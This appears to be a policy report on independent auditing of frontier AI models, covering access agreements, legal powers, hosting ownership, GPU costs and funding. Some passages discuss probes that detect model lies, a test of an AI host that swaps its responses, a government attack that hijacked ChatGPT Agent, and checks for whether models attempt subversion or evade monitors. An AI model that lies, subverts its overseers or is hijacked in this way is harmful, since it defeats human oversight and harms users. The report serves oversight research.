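Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it has less freedom to report conversations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety check, for example, Apollo would have to find evidence in the records or get OpenAI to confirm the account. If it could do neither, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this affected its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

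OpenAI also selects the people Apollo interviews, though Apollo can suggest them. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. An employee therefore couldn't discuss a concern with an assessor without OpenAI knowing, which removes much of the benefit of having outsiders on site.

Critics compared the agreements with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, who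 had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said that Altman had overpromised and that the company was quietly abandoning the promise. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI contests the suit.) Charnock and colleagues point out that states must also consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to them, partly to protect industrial secrets. But the agency keeps its inspection powers when a state rejects one person, while an evaluator under a voluntary contract may have to accept the veto or lose the work.

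OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to the safety claims under test.

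Access to training rewards, checkpoints and reasoning goes well beyond what outside evaluators of closed models usually receive, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies. But this isn't employee-like access as Charnock and colleagues use the term. They would give evaluators anything they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, whereas under OpenAI's agreements the assessor starts with a list and has to argue for additions. OpenAI tied the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. The accord requires an independent evaluator but, according to Reuters, doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

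Of the four, Goodfire is doing the work closest to internals research. It will use its own interpretability software to analyse OpenAI's models during training. This may be the deepest look at a closed model's activations that any outside company has publicly arranged, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to fix problems. Goodfire says it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire could still become a takeover target, which gives it a motive to please OpenAI. Its access may therefore show that internals research on a closed model is practical without showing that such research can hold the developer to account.

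### Legal powers and voluntary agreements

A government can require a developer to give access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's original timetable set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

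The phrase "other suitable technical means" in Article 92 seems broad enough to cover activations and gradients, although the article doesn't name them. The article leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to further Commission rules. Using this power doesn't require a government copy of the weights, so the developer could remain the host and still have to run a test that it would have refused a non-profit. But the article deals with access to models and doesn't provide for evaluators to work in the developer's offices for months or read its internal messages, so it can't replace an embedded assessment.

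Other rules bring in private evaluators. According to NPR, the AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. The EU's voluntary code of practice commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Charnock and colleagues also cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework. A developer could pass such an audit without giving the auditor access to its model's activations.

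The British and American institutes rely on developers' cooperation, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls its agreements with both voluntary. Such agreements can produce good work. OpenAI gave CAISI, the American centre, early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts later found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI reports this itself, which suggests it saw some benefit in the findings. The arrangement is less reassuring if an institute finds something that would delay a profitable release, because the developer can then withhold the next model from it.

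Compulsory evaluation would not be enough if the evaluator lacked staff or power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework under which the American centre would have to evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If, for example, each evaluation took six weeks and the deadline was four, every developer could release its model before the evaluation ended. The institute adds that with about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster than building a market of private assessors from scratch.

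An auditor that is independent of the developer may still depend on politicians. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* describes how the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and spent much of a year dismantling its predecessor's safety policies, then rebuilt a form of early testing under national security pressure. The commentary compares this with China, where services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Such a requirement gives officials strong legal power, which they may use to control what a model says about politics.

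Secrecy makes political influence harder to detect. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes an American framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The White House said it would keep the framework secret, and nothing requires the group in charge to disclose how it assesses models. In the preceding weeks, the process had no published criteria or clear legal basis, and Anthropic's leading models were shut down for 19 days after the export-control order described earlier. A developer that has been through this may be reluctant to give the government weights as well as early access, since a dispute over one could affect the other.

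A government institute with its own copy of a model can choose its questions and repeat its tests, but it may lose the freedom to publish. Parliament or Congress could protect that freedom by fixing the institute's remit in law, appointing its director for a set term and requiring it to publish at least a summary of each evaluation. Security officials could still withhold instructions for building weapons. Without these protections, the public might learn no more from a government host than from a developer.

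### Who owns and supplies a neutral facility

Auditors already have this kind of independence when a model's weights are public. Every GPT or Claude evaluation listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is a partnership with the developer. The three entries marked as having no company involvement all concern open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could download those models, so no developer had to agree to the questions, the timetable or the report. NDIF gives its users the same freedom.

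A neutral facility for closed models would start without that advantage. It would depend on developers to deliver the weights and to replace them when a new version came out. A developer unhappy with an audit could decline to supply the next version, leaving the facility's users to test a model that nobody else used any more.

Even if a developer willingly supplied its model to a neutral facility, parts of an audit would require more than the model. Apollo plans to test four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. A neutral facility could host tests of the second claim and much of the fourth, and an auditor could add probes and steering to both. Testing the first and third claims requires training records and logs of the models'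 internal use, so the developer would have to hand these over too or let the auditor in.

A host's ownership matters because it can change after developers and auditors have come to trust the host. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). NNsight relies on Hugging Face for its model outlines, but the sale does little immediate harm to research on public models because researchers can keep copies of the models elsewhere.

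A change like this would be more serious at a facility that held secret weights. Nvidia makes the chips on which most such facilities would run, and enclaves protect data only if the chip manufacturer and the host don't conspire. If one company both made the chips and ran the facility, developers and auditors would have to trust it not to attack its own customers. Nvidia has not proposed using Hugging Face as such a facility, but the purchase shows how quickly the owner of a trusted service can change.

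No form of ownership is neutral towards everyone. A university facility with a public grant is independent of developers, but the government could cancel the grant or attach conditions to it. A consortium of developers could supply money and models, but its members would vote on the rules for their own audits, and the largest might disadvantage newcomers. A non-profit with several kinds of funder would be better protected, as long as no single funder could remove its directors.

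The facility's contracts could add protections that its ownership doesn't provide. Each developer could promise to supply every major model for a fixed period and give up any right to approve findings, while keeping a right to redact defined secrets. If the facility changed owners, the contracts could let developers have their weights deleted and auditors have their tests destroyed. If a developer withdrew early, the facility could publish the date and the reason given. Such clauses would make it embarrassing for a developer to leave after a bad audit, but a developer could still refuse to sign them. Article 92 wouldn't clearly solve this, because it gives the Commission a right of access to a model but doesn't say that the developer must deliver a copy to someone else.

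## Who pays for the computing, and how much an audit needs

Even if every developer agreed to supply its models, a neutral facility would have to pay for machines that keep them loaded, whether or not anyone is using them. A developer that hosts outside access has already paid most of this cost, which is a large part of its advantage as a host. How large the advantage is depends on what the machines cost, how much of the time auditors use them, and how much computing an audit takes.

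### What it costs to keep a model loaded

A model can answer quickly only if its weights are already in GPU memory. The number of GPUs this takes is

parameters × bytes per weight ÷ memory per GPU,

rounded up. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the weights fill a little over 14 of them. If the host rents machines with eight H200s each, it needs two. That leaves about 256 gigabytes for the activations of the prompts in progress.

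EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent for an H200 at $6.88 an hour on 28 November. Sixteen cost $110.08 an hour, or about $964,000 for a year of 8,760 hours. The table applies the same price to other sizes. Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so the last three rows are only plausible examples.

| Model | Weights | H200s, in machines of eight | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
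|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, two bytes per weight | 810 GB | 8 | $55 | $482,000 |
| One trillion parameters, one byte | 1,000 GB | 8 | $55 | $482,000 |
| One trillion parameters, two bytes | 2,000 GB | 16 | $110 | $964,000 |
| Two trillion parameters, two bytes | 4,000 GB | 32 | $220 | $1.93 million |

These figures leave out engineers, guards and the security team, which for a secret model could easily cost more than the GPUs.

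GPU prices also vary with the measure used. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction price of $2.74 an hour and a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charged $5.19 for a reserved H100 in the United States from July, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). Its price for a reserved H200 was $6.87, almost exactly the market figure.

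Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an estimate that renting an H200 GPU became 160% more expensive during 2026. A grant that would have paid for 100 days of an H200 in January would have paid for about 38 days after that rise. A facility that owned its GPUs would avoid rent increases but would have to pay for them upfront.

### The price of idle machines

An auditor doesn't use a model all the time. Someone who runs an experiment for ten minutes may spend the next hour and a half reading the results, and the host pays for the GPUs throughout. The real price is therefore

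cost per useful hour = hourly price ÷ share of time in use.

If one auditor has a dedicated copy of the trillion-parameter model and uses it a tenth of the time, each hour of use costs $110.08 ÷ 0.1, or about $1,100. If six such auditors share the copy, the machines are busy 60% of the time and each hour of use costs about $183.

People who share machines have to wait for each other's jobs to finish. In a simple model of a queue, requests arrive at random, vary randomly in length, and run one at a time, as in the version of NDIF described earlier. If the machines are busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) times the average length of a job. The last column gives this wait for jobs that average ten minutes.

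| Auditors, each using a tenth of the time | Share of time in use | Cost per useful hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1,101 | 1 minute |
| 6 | 60% | $183 | 15 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | $122 | 90 minutes |

Going from six auditors to nine saves $61 per useful hour but makes everyone wait six times as long, so a sensible host would stop adding auditors well before the hardware is fully used. Software that runs several users' prompts together, as vLLM-Lens does, would shorten the queue.

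A lone auditor could also rent the machines only during working hours. Eight hours a day over a 20-day audit is 160 hours, which would cost about $17,600, compared with $74,000 for four weeks around the clock. This works only if the supplier rents by the hour. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, customers pay for the whole reservation when they book it. The auditor also couldn't run tests overnight.

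A developer that hosts the access can avoid most of the cost of idle hardware, because its customers keep the public model busy and an auditor's requests add only a little work. But if the auditor wants a version customers don't use, such as one without safeguards or a checkpoint from the middle of training, the developer has to load it into memory separately and pay for the hours it sits idle. This gives the developer a legitimate financial reason to offer auditors only the public model.

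### How much computing a test uses

The tests themselves can be very cheap. For their lie-detection experiment, Goyal and colleagues collected the activations for their probes by running 5,432 short conversations through Llama-3.3-70B on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. They recorded 1.2 GPU-hours of computing, which comes to about $3.50 at November's H100 price of $2.95 an hour. Keeping two H100s ready for a day costs about $142 at that price.

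A larger model raises the cost less than one might expect. The test of three lie detectors on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, described earlier, used 16 H100s for less than four and a half minutes, which comes to under $4. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the tested copy must have used much less than two bytes per weight. Reading activations on encrypted hardware can make a run take nearly five times as long, but the bill would still be under $20.

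Goyal and colleagues used about 458 GPU-hours to train probes, far more than they used to run the language models, because they trained them for 71,680 combinations of settings. Each fit took 23 seconds on average, so an auditor who already knows which probe to train needs very little computing. Open-ended searches, fine-tuning and tests in which a model works for hours as an agent need much more, and the amount varies too widely for one figure to be useful.

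The cost of using probes comes from keeping the model available. An auditor with $1,000 could run the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B hundreds of times on a shared machine, but could keep a private copy loaded for only about a week.

### Three tests of what an auditor needs

Goyal and colleagues studied how far an auditor can make up for a lack of one resource with more of another. They varied access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's final answer, through its scores, to its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data was the number of queries. Compute was the number of parameters in the auditor's own probe, so it excludes the cost of running the audited model.

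For each combination of the three, they trained a probe 64 times with different random choices and measured how well it did the audit. They then drew lines through the combinations that performed equally well. If a line runs from deep access with few queries to shallow access with many queries, the auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries, or the reverse.

In the fairness task, a model that outputs yes for 60% of one group of people and 45% of another has a gap of 0.15. The team trained 1,650 tiny classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and each probe estimated the gap using 4 to 100 queries.

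In the manipulation task, the developer hosting the model was dishonest. When the auditor sent a query, the developer returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to have the opposite answer and similar confidence. The probe had to tell swapped responses from honest ones across 1,500 tiny classifiers.

The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). They judged whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

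The table shows the average gains. For fairness, the gain is the reduction in the error of the estimated gap. For the other two tasks, it is the increase in AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Gain from | Fairness | Manipulation | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| More queries | 0.04 to 0.10, except for the smallest probes | Large up to about 100 queries per model, then little | 0.17 without hidden layers, about 0.06 with them |
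| Deeper access | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.08 from the score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, 0.05 from the first | 0.13 from the layer nearest the output, 0.01 or less from each further layer |
| Larger probe | 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, except for the smallest probes | At most 0.035 |

More queries make the estimate of a fairness gap more precise. An auditor who simply counted the answers to 100 queries, 50 for each group, would have a typical error of up to 0.1. With 10,000 queries, the error would be at most 0.01.

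Manipulation is the opposite case. With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probes scored about 0.5 regardless of probe size or the number of queries. A "yes" looks the same whether it belongs to the auditor's input or another one. The first hidden layer probably helped because it still carries traces of the input that later layers have lost.

Lie detection falls between the two. One hidden layer made up for having far less data, as noted earlier, but the probes did best with both, averaging 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 conversations. The trade-off between access and data depended on the model. Using only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08. Mistral was also the only model for which extra conversations could make up for the missing layers. A rule that set the level of access based on tests on Gemma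 would therefore set it too low for Mistral.

### A host with many GPUs and shallow access

A developer might offer auditors millions of free queries but no activations, which is close to what outside evaluators usually get. Based on the three tasks, whether this is enough seems to depend on what is being audited. It is nearly ideal for an audit of average outputs. When the audit looks for lies of a familiar kind, the auditor loses some accuracy, and the queries help only if someone also labels the replies as lies or honest answers. The host can't supply those labels. Free queries don't help an auditor check that the host returned the right response.

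The opposite offer, a few hundred queries with one hidden layer, would be better for an auditor who wants to detect lies. It would also cost the host little, and a cap on outgoing data would barely affect it. A facility like NDIF, with deep access and little hardware, could serve such an auditor well. Developers and auditors who are deadlocked over access could therefore bargain over the whole package. Goyal and colleagues want regulators to set requirements in the same way.

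The evidence for the exchange rates is weaker than their precision suggests. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks take five numbers as input and have 865 parameters, roughly a billionth as many as a trillion-parameter model. A few thousand random inputs cover most of what such a classifier can do, but no number of prompts does the same for a language model. A language model could look fair on average over many prompts and still treat two groups differently on one rare subject.

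In the manipulation task, the developer always returned real activations from another input. A host that altered activations to match the auditor's query might be harder to catch. Goyal and colleagues think that faking many layers consistently would be difficult, but they didn't test this.

The language models are a better guide, but the largest is many times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. The probes did badly on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and more data often made them worse. Probes for Llama and Mistral trained on 3,000 conversations did no better than guessing when the models gave a different answer from their usual one under pressure from a user with harmful intent. More activations from a closed model wouldn't necessarily fix this.

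The lie-detection result shows that a particular kind of small probe needs only one layer to detect a kind of lie it was trained on. It doesn't show that auditors need only one layer, though a developer could quote it as proof of that. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds, since better methods might get more from the same access. They also didn't test steering, fine-tuning or gradients, so their results don't cover audits that depend on changing the model.

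### Who pays now

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Its money comes from other sources. CNBC (2026) reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

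Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, in building capacity for this kind of work. The total isn't a fee for auditing Anthropic. Accenture will also work for other developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

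In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out the contradiction. Anthropic defends the direct payment as a response to urgency. It is also discussing pilots in which METR and other non-profits would use their own funds.

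Public bodies pay for the computing in Britain. The AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year and, separately, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. This is clearly enough to host a large model. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,444 GPUs, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per weight would need about 32 H100s, or 0.6% of that number.

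In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University a $9 million grant for NDIF, which also pays for training graduate students and for teaching materials. NDIF runs on machines at NCSA, which NSF supports separately. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* reports a further award for the two computer systems there, which many other projects also use. Renting NDIF's eight H200s on the open market would cost about $482,000 a year, so without a public supercomputer the grant would probably have bought a much smaller service.

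Every payer can stop paying, but they can withhold different things.

| Who pays | Example | What the payer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, in tokens | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for METR | More tokens, higher usage limits |
| Developer, in money | Anthropic for Accenture | The next contract, and other business between the two |
| Donors | METR's commitments | The next donation |
| Government budget | UK AI Security Institute | Next year's funding, machine time |
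| Research grant | NSF for NDIF | Renewal, time on the shared cluster |

Even donors who gave METR ten times as much money couldn't buy it access to activations that a developer refused to share.

### Whether free computing compromises an auditor

An auditor that accepts free tokens has received something of value from the company it is judging. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor is truly independent only if it does not fear losing its business after an unfavourable report. An auditor that relies on donated computing has a similar fear, because the developer reads the findings before deciding on the next donation.

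The open letter on embedded evaluators would not clearly forbid such gifts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the letter rules out payments or other rewards that depend on the findings. Tokens given before a test begins formally satisfy that rule. The letter's rule against other significant business, mentioned earlier, is a bigger problem for Accenture. When the two companies expanded their partnership, Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude.

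Defenders of free tokens reply that no non-profit could otherwise run frontier models. On cost alone, this argument is weak for METR but strong for smaller groups. A year's rent for the trillion-parameter model is about 1.4% of METR's new commitments, though METR may have to spread those over several years. It would have been 7% of what METR received in 2024, and few university groups could afford it.

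The reply is much stronger as a claim about permission. An auditor without the weights can't run a closed model on rented GPUs, so the developer is usually the only supplier of computing, at any price. METR could insist on paying the public price for released models instead of accepting free tokens. But it would still need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, which has no public price. Dependence on the developer for access is therefore a more serious problem than the free tokens, and refusing them would reduce that dependence only slightly.

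Auditors could still reduce the leverage that free tokens give a developer. They could pay for the tokens they use in their own engineering, since those are unrelated to audit access. For evaluations, the contract could fix the number of tokens in advance and require the developer to keep supplying them until the audit ends, whatever the auditor finds. Publishing the amount would let readers judge the size of the gift.

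Auditors that refuse company money can still face criticism. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### Levies, pooled funds and public machines

A levy would oblige every large developer to pay into a fund. A separate body would distribute the money to auditors and hosts, so no developer could punish an auditor by cutting its funding. Keeping one trillion-parameter model loaded for each of five developers would cost about $4.8 million a year in rent, which a small levy could cover. If each developer had revenue of $10 billion (an invented figure), a levy of 0.1% would raise $50 million from the five, leaving most of the money for staff and security. But a levy would require a law, and the companies that pay it would lobby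 over the rate and who runs the fund.

A voluntary pooled fund could start sooner, but contributors can leave. If two companies supplied most of the money, the fund would depend on keeping both. Having contributors pay for several years in advance would help.

The UK government offers researchers grants of up to £1 million through the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and AWS provides up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. At AWS's July price for an H200, £5 million would keep a trillion-parameter model loaded for more than five years. The credits would pay for a lot of work on open models, but they would not give researchers access to a closed model's weights.

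Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposes that governments license "independent verification organizations" to test AI companies against safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that auditors who depend on large developers for revenue would otherwise have a reason to start "rubber-stamping". The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, includes such organisations, and California's governor has signed two bills on them, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. Licensing lets the state remove a careless auditor, but if developers still chose and paid their own auditor, they could pick the most lenient one on the list.

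Auditors who used public computers would not have to rent computing. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* sets out plans for up to £2 billion of public investment, including more than £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers, 20 times as large by 2030. It guarantees dedicated capacity for the AI Security Institute, but outside auditors would have to compete for time. The 2025 call for Isambard-AI invited short projects in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security, so anyone wanting to audit a commercial model would have had to present the work as one of these.

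Shared supercomputers are also a poor place for secret weights, for the security reasons given earlier, so a government that wanted to host closed models for outsiders would have to set aside separate machines. It could afford to leave them idle much of the time, because hosting a second trillion-parameter model would add less than $1 million a year at November's prices. It would also need the developer to deliver the weights.
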